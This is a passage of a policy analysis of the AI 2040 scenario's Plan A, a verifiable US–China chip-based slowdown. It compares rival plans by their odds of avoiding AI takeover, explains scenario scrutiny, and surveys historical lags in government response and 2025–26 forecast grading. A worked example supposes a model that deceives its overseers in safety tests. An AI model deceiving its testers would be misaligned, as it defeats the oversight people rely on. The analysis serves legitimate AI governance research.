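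The leading country has less to gain from a tie. Kokotajlo answers that AI threatens its owner in ways nuclear weapons do not. He thinks advanced AI could turn on the country that built it, which a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to do, and that a president could use it against domestic opponents, which is hard to do with nuclear weapons. In his view, these risks give Americans outside the leading companies a reason to want limits even while their country is winning.

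*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* points out that China's motives for agreeing rest largely on an American lead in AI and computing power, so the agreement would be harder to reach if that lead disappeared. The treaty in the Metaculus workshop's blackmail story had the same weakness.

### How the plan deals with cheating

In the story, neither government trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both try to break it. The team relies on the chips because training a leading model takes a very large number of them, in datacentres that are hard to hide, and only a few factories can make them.

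Owners of the largest datacentres and their suppliers first declare their big purchases and sales. The declarations start with companies that bought the equivalent of more than 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip widely used for AI), worth about $100 million, and within a year they cover far smaller owners. Analysts in many countries compare what sellers and buyers report, and each side sends inspectors to the other's sites. Devices in the datacentres check that the machines only run finished models and don't train new ones. By the end of 2029, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of the world's AI chips.

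Alexander's own figure for hidden chips is 1.5% of the total. If research speed were proportional to computing power, a secret project of that size would need about 67 years to do what all the chips together could do in one. But research speed isn't strictly proportional to computing power, and a secret project could also copy published work. Alexander reports that the team's modelling suggests such a project would need somewhat more than ten years to produce a decisive advantage.

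Transparency helps cheats as well as inspectors, because both can read the published methods. The team therefore recommends that companies keep the weights of their best models closed. The Consortium also tries to slow the discovery of better algorithms, so that progress comes mainly from more chips, because a government can switch off a datacentre but can't recall a published algorithm. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the team says its members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain.

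The team proposes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction to deter either side from abandoning the agreement. China builds its new datacentres in Canada, where American forces could quickly seize them, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia, within reach of Chinese forces. If the agreement collapsed, each owner would destroy its chips before the other could take them. If the chips survived, Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox, a new race could start with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as the old one.

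### Why the pause ends

The same fear of collapse explains why Plan A lets AI advance at all after 2030. START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, together lasted about three decades, but Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 and the treaty expired in 2026. Hidden projects also make progress over time, and better chips and algorithms will eventually let a small laboratory train a dangerous system without inspectors finding it. The team concludes that the world should use the agreement to solve the safety problem within a decade or two.

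*AI 2040* estimates a 48% chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years, a figure Friedman cites in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If the annual risk is constant, the agreement has a little under a one-half chance of reaching the end of 2040 intact and about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years. *AI 2040* gives Plan A a 3% to 15% chance of happening at all. If the 48% applies once governments have adopted the plan, the chance that they adopt it and the agreement stays intact for ten years is roughly 2% to 8%.

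Kokotajlo and his colleagues gave Rodriguez and Cox a slightly higher range, 5% to 20%, for Plan A or something like it. The phrase "or something like it" may account for the entire difference. It could cover a deal on chip inspections without the research transparency, but there are no resolution criteria to settle whether it does.

### The plans the team did not choose

In the story, American leaders in 2029 could also have chosen one of four other plans. In a supplement, Lifland estimated how each would turn out if attempted from early 2029, and five authors estimated the odds of that plan happening.

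| Plan | What the United States does | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Authors' odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees with China on a slowdown that each can verify | 72% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI programme and spends the extra lead on safety | 50% | 8–15% |
| C | Lets the leading company spend part of its lead on safety | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Races at close to full speed | 25% | 25–50% |
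| S | Seeks an international halt to more capable AI for at least several years | No estimate | No separate estimate |

Lifland says he is very much not confident in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is substantially better than B, C or D. The authors also disagree about the alternatives. Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, and Greenblatt gives it 55%. A supplement adds a version of Plan C in which the government imposes the slowdown through domestic rules, and gives it odds of 8% to 25%.

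All five authors who gave odds consider Plan D the most likely, so it is the best starting point for understanding the AI Futures Project's forecast of American policy. Plan A is the project's proposal for changing the expected outcome.

The choice between Plan A and Plan S is closer than the table suggests. The team writes that Plan S might be better, though it expects the halt to collapse within about a decade and the race to resume with little safety research done in the meantime. But its 48% estimate is for a different, more complicated agreement. A simple ban could last longer because governments would have fewer rules to argue about or get wrong.

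### How scenario scrutiny works

The team wrote Plan A as a story to test it, using a method it had described in October 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. The writer keeps asking what happens next until the proposal has either solved the problem or failed. At each step, the writer also checks whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already made the moves that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor has an obviously better move, the writer must either let the actor make it or explain why it doesn't.

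The post describes several faults that this can expose. A call for the "democratic" development of AGI may contain no plan. A proposal to retrain displaced workers may rest on a bad analogy, because a machine that can do any office job can also learn the jobs people retrain for. A strategy of beating China to AGI usually leaves out what the winner would do next.

Take a simple invented proposal. Congress requires any American company whose new model fails a safety test to stop training for 90 days.

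1. **Set the scene.** In June 2027 the leading American company finds that its new model deceives its overseers in tests. One American rival is six weeks behind, and the best Chinese company is three months behind.
2. **Ask what happens next.** The leader stops. Its American rival catches up in mid-July and the Chinese company in early September, with models that may have the same fault. The leader resumes work with no lead. Its researchers have gained 90 days to study the problem, but dangerous models have arrived elsewhere on schedule.
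3. **Look for better moves.** The leader could have avoided the pause by choosing an easier test, or by not looking for deception at all. Its rival gains from every failure the leader reports, and both companies have reason to ask the President for an exemption.
4. **Change the proposal.** Outside testers choose the test, and a failure stops work on comparable models at every American company. This removes the reward for not looking and protects the honest company from its American rival.
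5. **Check that the pieces fit.** The testers need access to unreleased models by June 2027, so Congress has to grant that access, and somebody has to hire them, months earlier.
6. **Vary the assumptions.** If the Chinese company is a year behind, a 90-day pause costs little. If it is three weeks behind, the President will probably grant the exemption unless China stops too.

The proposal ends up with an earlier starting date, a wider scope and a condition about China. Plan A changed in a similar way. The team had the two governments agree to a pause in the scenario, then realised that much of the technology for checking compliance would not exist yet. It added a crash programme to develop that technology, which changed what it recommended governments do first.

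A proposal that works in one scenario may still fail in others. The team compares the exercise to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand before awarding a contract but which doesn't prove that the builder deserves the job. Imagining a scenario in detail may also lead a writer to think it more likely than it is.

In the comments, one reader objected that leaders don't follow their incentives, citing Trump's tariffs and export controls. The AI Futures Project replied that it wasn't claiming the world was in equilibrium. A plan may depend on a president acting against his interests, it said, but its author should then argue that he probably will. A second reader thought the method left out authority, since a writer can make a pause look workable by describing what happens after it starts without showing who had the power to order it.

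### Does Plan A pass its own test?

Friedman argues that it fails at the first step because a writer can't stress-test a policy while assuming the political transformation that the policy needs. He accepts that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI, but a shared fear doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sees whose research and who inspects sites with military links.

His central argument is that the concessions Plan A uses to attract China, opening American research to it and giving its companies time to catch up, are the ones most likely to make the agreement unacceptable in Washington. A version that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can establish whether a country is obeying the terms, but that wouldn't make the terms acceptable to both countries.

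The team's main answer is that the United States would gain safety in return for what it gives up. This argument works for officials who believe that AI might escape control or give one person too much power. It has little force with officials who doubt both and expect to win, and a president would have to persuade those officials. The agreement therefore depends more on what American officials come to believe by 2029 than on how well the inspections work. The plan's rule lets the team assume that officials will hold the beliefs the agreement requires, so the outcome can't count as a forecast.

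Friedman also doubts that any president could do what the story requires. Private companies own the laboratories and datacentres, Congress controls the money, courts hear the lawsuits, and the Senate must consent to a formal treaty. He says the plan assumes that America could command industry as China does, and that China would be as open to auditors as America is. The team itself says several parts of the verification work are behind schedule or have not started, yet in its story, verification goes from early prototypes to inspections of nearly all the world's chips in about three years.

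He objects that the datacentres in Canada and Mongolia would be easy targets, which make a crisis more dangerous. A nuclear power can wait before it responds if its submarines would survive a first strike. But a country whose chips sit within the other side's reach has to decide quickly whether to destroy them, and a false alarm could lead it to do so. Mowshowitz quotes another critic who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting the datacentres, but Mowshowitz doesn't think persuading them would be an especially hard part of the plan if the money were good enough.

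Kokotajlo has cited the Second World War as a precedent for cooperation without trust. The United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly, even while Soviet spies were penetrating the Manhattan Project. He expects Plan A to work similarly, with hundreds of officials on each side in daily contact rather than one signing ceremony. The example supports the claim that rivals can work together under an immediate threat. But Germany had already attacked the Soviet Union and declared war on the United States, whereas Plan A requires both governments to act before AI has done comparable harm.

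In August 2026 he said on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he might regret writing a story in which almost nothing important happens before the deal with China. He now thinks serious domestic rules would be easier to pass and would make a deal more likely. That month the team published tentative proposals for such rules, including a temporary pause and a minimum share of computing power for serving customers. This change addresses part of Friedman's criticism, since Friedman also recommends starting with narrow obligations and limited inspections. It also gives forecasters earlier policy events to look for.

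A reader of the announcement of *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) also asked why neither candidate in 2028 would promise to take over the unpopular AI companies, if both are competing to look toughest on them. He thought the Defense Production Act and past nationalisations gave the government enough authority to do so. *AI 2040* partly covers this idea in Plan B, which merges the big American laboratories into one project under the President. But in the main story the companies stay in private hands through an election about their power, and *AI 2040* doesn't explain why well enough.

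Some critics reject Plan A, the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, as too weak. In a forum discussion, one commenter warned that limits on datacentres might not help if researchers published an algorithm that could produce superintelligence on modest hardware. He wanted governments to restrict the spread of AI research itself. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but that he was open to them if there was enough political will. Another participant asked what would happen once both governments knew of such an algorithm, since each could then run it in secret. This is a problem for the commenter's proposal as well as for Plan A.

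Others reject the premise that superintelligence is coming soon. Mowshowitz reports that this was the loudest objection, and he agrees that anyone who holds this view should oppose the plan. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If development was always going to take a decade, governments would take on the plan's burdens for a slower pace they would have had without it.

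### Several futures instead of one

A government can't rely on a single scenario if its premise is wrong. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote five instead. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) combines expert consultation with morphological analysis, in which planners list the possible values of each uncertain factor and examine the combinations.

The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and started with 25 factors that might shape the course of AI. It reduced these to two main variables for the published scenarios. The first is whether AI that automates research quickly leads to fully autonomous general-purpose systems, or progress levels off and leaves narrower tools. The second is how concentrated the development of advanced AI becomes.

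Whether a policy is a good one can depend on which future it is meant for. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI* treats openly released models as useful because they support innovation and prevent a few owners from gaining too much power, provided that society can defend itself against misuse. Under Plan A, the weights of the best models stay closed because secret projects could exploit them. Both positions can be right, since openness is more dangerous if a stolen or downloaded model can start improving itself within months.

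The UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, also uses sets of five futures. It published one set for 2030 alongside the 2023 AI Safety Summit and another in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). The 2023 set varied how capable AI becomes, who owns and controls it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how countries get along. In the most advanced future, "Advanced AI on a Knife Edge", very capable systems seem to be under control, but nobody can be sure they will stay that way. In "AI Disappoints", at the other extreme, progress falls short of hopes. The two call for nearly opposite policies, so ministers can't prepare by planning only for the future they find most appealing.

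Sets like these contain fewer policy events that can be dated than AI 2040 does, so they are harder to score. They are more useful for finding policies that work in only one future. For example, a British plan to buy access to the best American models might do well if progress is gradual and several companies compete to sell, but it would fail if the leading company kept its best system in-house, as OpenBrain does in *AI 2027*.

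### Planning by what a state must be able to do

Officials who can't tell which future is coming can still identify the abilities a government would need in each, then build the ones that recur. The Centre for Future Generations names three: technical expertise throughout government, policy processes that can respond quickly as AI changes, and better foresight.

The plans in AI 2040 provide a small set of scenarios for this exercise. Plans A and S can't begin until governments know where the advanced chips are, and an American government following Plan B would want the same information to find China's chips. Under Plan A, and under any version of Plan C that relies on regulation, officials need staff who can evaluate unreleased models. Protecting model weights matters in nearly every case, because a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it, and a ceiling on capability is easier to evade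 with a stolen model. By contrast, the ability to run a very large public dividend matters mainly if the economy grows as fast as Plan A assumes.

The AI Futures Project drew a similar list of recommendations from its own single scenario. In September 2026, its one-page summary for policymakers recommended more transparency, more AI specialists in government, chip tracking, enforcement of existing export controls, and research on verification. None of these requires China's agreement, and most would be useful even if superintelligence took decades. Adopting all five would not commit a government to Plan A, so a forecaster shouldn't count them as evidence that the 2029 agreement will happen.

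Another weakness of this approach is that almost any ability looks useful in some future, so officials could use it to justify a larger budget without setting priorities. The Centre recommends pairing scenarios with specific, quantified projections, which would help to rank the abilities. For chip tracking, for example, forecasters could estimate the probability that by the end of 2027 the US Commerce Department will be able to give the owner and location of 95% of the advanced AI chips sold in the previous year. If that probability were low, officials could conclude that Plans A and S were not yet available to them, whatever the next president decided.

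## How long governments took to act after past shocks

In *AI 2027*, the White House creates its Oversight Committee within a month of a newspaper leak. In *AI 2040*, a new American president proposes joint regulation to China and reaches an agreement within the year. A forecaster can check these timelines against a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to suggest how long an event usually takes. Most of the cases below are American because most of the forecasts are about the US government.

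### Lags by type of response

Emergency laws are those that Congress treated as urgent and passed with much less than its usual procedure.

| Type of response | Shock or starting point | Response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive action | Roosevelt hears of Einstein's letter on atomic bombs, 11 October 1939 | He convenes a board on uranium, by 19 October 1939 | 8 days |
| Executive action | Einstein writes the letter, 2 August 1939 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb, 19 January 1942; the Army sets up the Manhattan Engineer District, 13 August 1942 | 2 years 5 months; 3 years |
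| Executive action | First Soviet atomic test, 29 August 1949 | Truman orders faster work on the hydrogen bomb, 31 January 1950 | 5 months |
| Executive action | Wuhan reports an outbreak of pneumonia, 31 December 2019 | The US restricts entry from China, 31 January 2020 | 31 days |
| Emergency law | Terrorist attacks, 11 September 2001 | Patriot Act, 26 October 2001 | 45 days |
| Emergency law | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Bank rescue law, 3 October 2008 | 18 days |
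| Emergency law | Wuhan outbreak, 31 December 2019 | CARES Act, 27 March 2020 | 87 days |
| Ordinary law | Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 360 days |
| Ordinary law | Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | NASA's founding law, 29 July 1958; National Defense Education Act, 2 September 1958 | 298 days; 333 days |
| Ordinary law | Lehman Brothers fails, 15 September 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation, 21 July 2010 | 22 months |
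| Ordinary law | European Commission proposes the AI Act, 21 April 2021 | The Act enters into force, 1 August 2024; its first bans apply, 2 February 2025 | 3 years 3 months; 3 years 9 months |
| Treaty | Hiroshima | The US presents the Baruch Plan, 14 June 1946 | 10 months to a proposal; no agreement |
| Treaty | Hiroshima | Partial Test Ban Treaty, 5 August 1963; first limits on long-range missiles, 26 May 1972 | 18 years; almost 27 years |

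The time an executive branch takes to act varies widely because its actions range from forming a committee to building an industry. OSTI's *Einstein's Letter* describes how the economist Alexander Sachs brought Einstein's warning about the bomb to President Roosevelt. In his reply, *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein* (1939), Roosevelt said he had already convened a board on uranium with Army and Navy representatives. According to the Department of Energy's *Timeline of Events*, he approved production of the bomb only after the National Academy of Sciences had reported that one was feasible. By then the United States had been at war for six weeks. The government thus responded to the physicists within weeks of hearing from them but took more than two years to approve a full programme. The committee in *AI 2027* is closer to the uranium board, while the government project that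 Aschenbrenner predicts is closer to the full programme, which he uses as his analogy.

Congress passed the three emergency laws within three months. Congressional Digest's *Recent Action on the USA PATRIOT Act* describes four versions of that bill, starting with one the administration proposed shortly after the September 11 attacks. The Senate passed the bill 96–1 on 11 October, according to the Congressional Record on govinfo, and the House passed a similar bill the next day. The first attempt to pass a bank rescue failed on 29 September 2008. Calomiris and Khan (2015) say in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions* that the stock market's reaction then weakened some of the resistance.

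The two economic rescues mostly provided money, and the Patriot Act gave investigators new powers. Writing lasting rules for a large industry took much longer. Congress took 22 months to pass Dodd-Frank, and regulators did not adopt one of its best-known parts, the Volcker rule against banks trading for their own profit, until December 2013. A law that required AI companies to test and license their models would resemble Dodd-Frank more than the bank rescue.

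Even Sputnik did not immediately lead to a law. The congressional analyst Eilene Galloway, quoted by NASA, remembered the reaction on Capitol Hill as "almost as if a bomb had fallen". Hearings began the month after the launch, but Eisenhower did not send Congress a draft law until April 1958. He proposed to build the space agency from an existing aeronautics agency, which was easier than starting from nothing.

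The EU figure measures how long a planned law took, since the Commission was not reacting to one shock. OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 was a shock, but it came halfway through the process. European lawmakers then added rules for general-purpose models to the draft and reached a political deal about a year later, in December 2023. Those rules began to apply in August 2025. The rules for high-risk systems were originally due in August 2026 but now start in December 2027.

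Treaties took the longest, because they need at least two governments to be willing at the same time. Bernard Baruch presented a US plan for international control of atomic research to the United Nations only ten months after Hiroshima, but the Soviet Union opposed it and tested its own bomb three years later.

When both sides are frightened and have a text to work from, the lag can be short. The Partial Test Ban Treaty came 18 years after Hiroshima but only nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Britain and the United States had proposed a draft two months before the crisis. Outside arms control, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals in September 1987, 28 months after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer, and they had signed a framework convention shortly before that report. An American-Chinese agreement in the first year of a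 presidency would be very fast by these standards, though less so if negotiators had started drafting it years earlier.

### When to start the clock

The 18-day response to Lehman's failure looks much slower if the count starts earlier. Hennessey and Lazear point out in *Observations on the Financial Crisis* (2013) that a slow-motion crisis had been under way for a full year by mid-September 2008. In *The Financial Crisis* (2009), Phillip Swagel, who was an assistant secretary at the Treasury during the crisis, dates the first disruption of credit markets to August 2007. The rescue law took almost 14 months from that date, and nearly seven from the collapse of the investment bank Bear Stearns in March 2008.

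The education law has the same problem. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that the administration was already working on the underlying issues before Sputnik, and that the usual account leaves this out by starting with the launch. If so, the 333 days cover only the last part of a longer process.

The 18-day lag began with a public bankruptcy, but a dangerous AI capability may exist long before it causes visible harm. A forecaster who counts 18 days from the day a company finishes training a dangerous model is assuming either that the model causes a crisis at once or that officials react to a warning as they would to a disaster.

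### Why a ready proposal matters

The political scientist John Kingdon offered one explanation for these differences in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He divided policymaking into three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people compete to get officials to notice an issue and see it in a particular way. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and revise them until enough people find them workable and acceptable. The politics stream determines whether officials have the motive and opportunity to act. Major change becomes possible when the three streams come together during a policy window, which is usually brief.

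Attention can jump to a new problem very quickly, but proposals for major change take years or decades to mature (Cairney 2018, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*). Cairney quotes Kingdon's conclusion that once a window opens, "it is too late to develop a new proposal from scratch". Successful campaigners therefore prepare a solution first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Cairney compares the moment of decision to a space launch, which controllers will abort unless every condition is right.

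The bank rescue shows the advantage of preparation. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked his staff in February 2008 to explore options with the Federal Reserve, according to a Brookings history of the crisis (2018). After Bear Stearns collapsed in March, Swagel and his colleague Neel Kashkari wrote what became known as the "break-the-glass" memo. It went through more than a dozen versions by the end of April. They listed four choices: buy the banks' bad assets, insure those assets, buy stakes in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages with a government guarantee. They had a fund of about $500 billion in mind.

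All four needed approval from Congress, and Swagel saw no chance of getting it. The economy was still growing, and the government was just beginning to send out tax rebates. He expected Congress to act only if Paulson and Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke announced that the financial system was close to collapse, and by then it might be too late.

That moment came in September. Lehman failed, a large money market fund could no longer pay investors a full dollar per share, and major companies told the Treasury they might soon run short of cash. On 18 September, Paulson and Bernanke asked congressional leaders for $700 billion to buy bad assets, the first option in the memo. Bush signed the bill into law 15 days later. As markets kept falling, the Treasury switched to buying stakes in banks, the third option, and announced that plan on 13 October.

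Without the memo, officials would have had to compare the options and work through them with the Federal Reserve during a panic. That work had taken weeks in the spring. But the memo only listed options and contained no legislative text, and it went unused for almost five months because Congress wasn't ready. It helps explain why officials moved quickly after 18 September, but it could not have gotten the law passed in May.

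### Shocks that produced little or no law

All the American laws in the table exist because a policy window opened and officials used it, so the sample leaves out windows that closed without a law. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) write that many windows for major change open but most close before anyone can use them. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) lists common obstacles, including limited time and money, political disagreement and new shocks that draw attention away.

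The education law nearly failed too. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), the former committee clerk Stewart McClure recalled that the Senate had passed many bills to aid schools, but the House had killed them. After Sputnik he urged his chairman, Lister Hill, to present education spending as defence. Hill's staff spent several weeks collecting ideas from scientists, engineers and language teachers, and had a bill by January.

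Yet TIME's *Dead Calm for Federal Aid* reported that by the summer of 1958 the demand for action had faded to "a whisper", and the House and Senate bills were both stuck in committee as Congress prepared to go home. McClure credited the bill's House sponsor, Carl Elliott, with saving it. Elliott focused the argument on whether students should get scholarships or loans, let opponents defeat the scholarships, and then got the rest passed. If he had failed, nobody would cite this case as an example of a government responding to a shock within a year.

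Congress did much less after these five shocks:

| Shock | What Congress did |
|---|---|
| Oklahoma City bombing, 19 April 1995 | Passed an anti-terrorism law, which Clinton signed on 24 April 1996, 371 days later |
| Near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, September 1998 | Passed no new limits on hedge funds, and in December 2000 exempted most privately traded derivatives from oversight |
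| Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 20 April 2010 | The House passed a bill on offshore drilling in July; the Senate never voted on it |
| Sandy Hook school shooting, 14 December 2012 | A Senate proposal for wider background checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed; the next major gun law came in 2022 |
| Equifax announces the theft of about 145 million people's data, 7 September 2017 | Made credit freezes free in May 2018, but passed no general law on data security |

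The first table contains five shocks that led Congress to legislate: Hiroshima, Sputnik, the 2001 attacks, Lehman's failure and the pandemic. The median lag from each shock to the first law listed for it is 87 days. Adding the five weaker cases, and treating the last four as having no adequate law, raises the median to about a year, or about 11 months if free credit freezes count as a response to the Equifax breach.

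The share of shocks that led to a law within three months also drops, from three in five to three in ten. The lower share is still not an estimate of how often Congress acts, because the cases were selected by outcome, with strong responses in the first group and weak ones in the second. A fair sample would select events without regard to outcome, for example by including every event that led the national news for ten days in a row. Even so, a forecaster should estimate the probability that Congress acts at all before using a lag from cases in which it did.

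Executive action seems less sensitive to this problem. The Interior Department suspended deepwater drilling within six weeks of the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Obama announced 23 executive measures on guns 33 days after Sandy Hook, although none could require background checks for all private sales, as a law could. A president can often act even when Congress won't pass a law, so an early executive step is more plausible in a scenario timeline than an early statute.

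### Would fast AI progress change the lag?

Secrecy could slow the response to AI. Newspapers reported Sputnik and Lehman's failure within hours, but in the *AI 2027* scenario, Congress is uninformed until a leak, so the usual political process begins months after the capability is developed.

The warning signs may also be hard to interpret. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain that Kingdon's framework applies when people can understand the same problem in more than one way. If a model deceives its testers, a safety researcher might see a threat to human control, while the company sees a defect that more training will fix. A defence official might care mainly about whether China has a similar model. Cairney distinguishes this ambiguity from uncertainty, which more evidence can reduce. Officials could not determine from another test result which of these problems they are facing. Some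 problems also seem to fade before they get worse. Financial conditions appeared to improve for several months in the spring of 2008, just after the Treasury had prepared for an emergency.

Industry opposition can block a proposal for years. The Eisenhower administration supported money for school buildings, but federal school aid still met resistance, much of which McClure blamed on the US Chamber of Commerce. AI companies have more at stake, and *AI 2027* predicts that advisers from the technology industry will talk the President out of taking them over.

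Existing executive powers could make the response faster. The committee in *AI 2027* needs no new law, and neither did the pandemic orders for medical supplies that jhallard describes. But a power written for one kind of emergency may not fit another. A Brookings legal history of the financial crisis (2018) describes the tools available before September 2008 as few and narrow, and some as antiquated. Swagel advises academics who want the government to "force" a company to do something to name the section of the US legal code that allows it. People who write scenario timelines could do the same.

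Officials also have more proposals to choose from than they did when ChatGPT appeared. They can borrow from the EU's AI Act, California's transparency law or the domestic rules that the AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026. These would help most in a crisis like the ones their drafters had in mind. For example, a law that requires companies to publish safety plans gives officials little help in deciding whether to shut down a particular model.

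AI could speed up the officials' own work and might suggest options they would otherwise miss, as it did in the Taiwan game. An AI assistant might have written the break-the-glass memo in a day and collected the ideas for the education bill in a week. It would have done much less to shorten the longest delay in the 2008 case, the months after the memo was ready when there were not yet enough votes to act on it.

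Shorter lags are therefore most plausible for executive action, which needs fewer people to agree. A first executive step within weeks of a visible AI crisis would fit the historical record, but a law that quickly would be exceptional. If AI sped up research as much as *AI 2027* depicts for August 2027, about three years of progress at the old pace would happen in the 45 days it took to pass the Patriot Act.

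## What governments and companies did in 2025 and 2026

Ten months after publishing its AI 2027 scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI had advanced at about 65% of the scenario's pace up to the end of 2025.

### What the 65% measures

The team calculated a pace for each of the 15 numerical predictions, with 100% meaning that events moved as fast as in the story. Seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which the team considers a weaker sign of progress than what AI can do. It therefore averaged the paces within each category before averaging across categories, and got results between 58% and 66%. The plain average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

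The individual results vary widely. In the scenario, AI scores 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software. The actual score rose from 72% to only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's revenue reached an annual rate of about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could finish 80% of the time grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the team's model. This was 66% of the pace in the graph the team first published, which contained an error.

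The AI Futures Project also gave itself a poor grade for its forecast of how much AI speeds up research. It had overestimated the effect in early 2025, before METR published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. In a reply to a reader, it said this overestimate arguably made the grade too harsh, since AI did become more useful during the year.

In the story, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so it moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. In July 2026, it added a note estimating that progress was at about 75% of the story's pace.

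Outside estimates disagree on how fast AI is moving relative to the scenario, so no single percentage describes the pace. One reader posted a figure of 70% for March 2026, but ChatGPT had produced it, partly from OpenAI's own test results. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* points to a slower pace, and METR's November report on Anthropic points to a faster one.

None of these figures measures the accuracy of the forecasts of government action. The team's February grading covers only the chapters on 2025, in which governments take no action. In one sentence of those chapters, OpenBrain assures officials that its model will refuse malicious requests, but the team's comment on that passage covers only hacking and biological weapons. The team graded its own forecasts and chose both the measures and the method of averaging. It published a spreadsheet of the results and admitted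 several errors, so outsiders can check its work, but nobody independent has repeated the grading for the policy events.

One of the admitted errors matters for policy. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the AI Futures Project put the real lead at zero to two months. It also agreed with a reader that the public was getting the best coding models only about a month after the companies' own staff. Congress stays passive in the scenario partly because OpenBrain hides its best systems, but at the end of 2025 the gap between internal and public systems was much smaller than in the story.

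### Nine forecasts and the nearest real events

The table compares the main policy events in *AI 2027* with what had happened by early December 2026. Many of the American dates come from *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, two analysts at its research service. A close match agrees with the story on who acted, which instrument they used and what effect it had. A partial match agrees on two of these, and a miss agrees on one or none. Dates don't affect the grade.

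| Event in the story | Story date | Nearest real event | Real date | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China begins to nationalise its AI research | Mid-2026 | China undoes Meta's $2 billion purchase of Manus, which makes AI agents | 2026 | Miss |
| The Pentagon expands its contracts with OpenBrain | Late 2026 | The Pentagon signs contracts worth up to $200 million each with four AI companies | July 2025 | Close |
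| OpenBrain shows officials a model it has not released | February 2027 | An executive order calls for voluntary government evaluation of new models | 2 June 2026 | Partial |
| The President adds security rules to OpenBrain's contract | February 2027 | The Pentagon excludes Anthropic after they fail to agree on terms | 27 February to 3 March 2026 | Miss |
| The UK's AI Security Institute learns nothing about the newest models | May 2027 | Washington holds back a new Anthropic model from the institute for 17 days | September 2026 | Miss |
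| The White House tightens export controls on chips | August 2027 | The Commerce Department bars foreigners from two Anthropic models | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Partial |
| Officials plan to use the Defense Production Act on weaker AI companies | August 2027 | The Pentagon threatens to use it on Anthropic | February 2026 | Partial |
| American diplomats consider an arms control treaty, and Chinese overtures fail | August 2027 | The US and China agree to an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents | September 2026 | Partial |
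| The White House creates the Oversight Committee | October 2027 | Six companies sign a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits | 29 September 2026 | Miss |

Only the first two events were due by December 2026, so the scenario's policy record so far is one close match and one miss. The other seven rows compare real events with forecasts for 2027, which may still come true.

The grades also depend on a rule chosen after the events. The British row is graded a miss because the American government held back the model, whereas in the story OpenBrain holds back its model through a loophole in its agreement. A grader who considered only the effect would call it a hit, since British testers went without an important model in both cases. The same grader would give the row on export controls a lower grade.

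Some events in the story have no obvious public counterpart, such as China's theft of model weights and the Pentagon's plan to strike Chinese datacentres. A few are secret in the story too, so an outside grader might never learn that they had happened.

### A close match: the Pentagon's contracts

In April 2025, a forecaster could have turned the Pentagon prediction into a question by asking whether the Defense Department would sign a contract worth at least $100 million directly with a leading American AI company, for cyber operations, data analysis or research, by the end of 2026.

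Three months later, the Pentagon agreed to contracts of up to $200 million each with four companies, including Anthropic, to speed up its adoption of advanced AI. The question should have specified whether "worth" meant this limit or the money actually paid. If the limit counts, the forecast came true well before its deadline. But if the forecaster had required the expansion to begin in the last three months of 2026, as a literal reading of the story suggests, the forecast would have been wrong because the expansion began too early.

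The forecast was also fairly easy because, like Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of chip controls, it extended something that had already started. Anthropic said in June 2024 that it had become the first company to put frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose kind, on classified government networks. So the Pentagon was already becoming a customer when the team published.

The real contracts involve more suppliers than the fictional one, in which officials depend on OpenBrain. By 1 May 2026, according to Harris and Cho, the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies, but not Anthropic, on its classified systems. A government with eight suppliers can manage if it loses one.

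### A miss: the terms Anthropic refused

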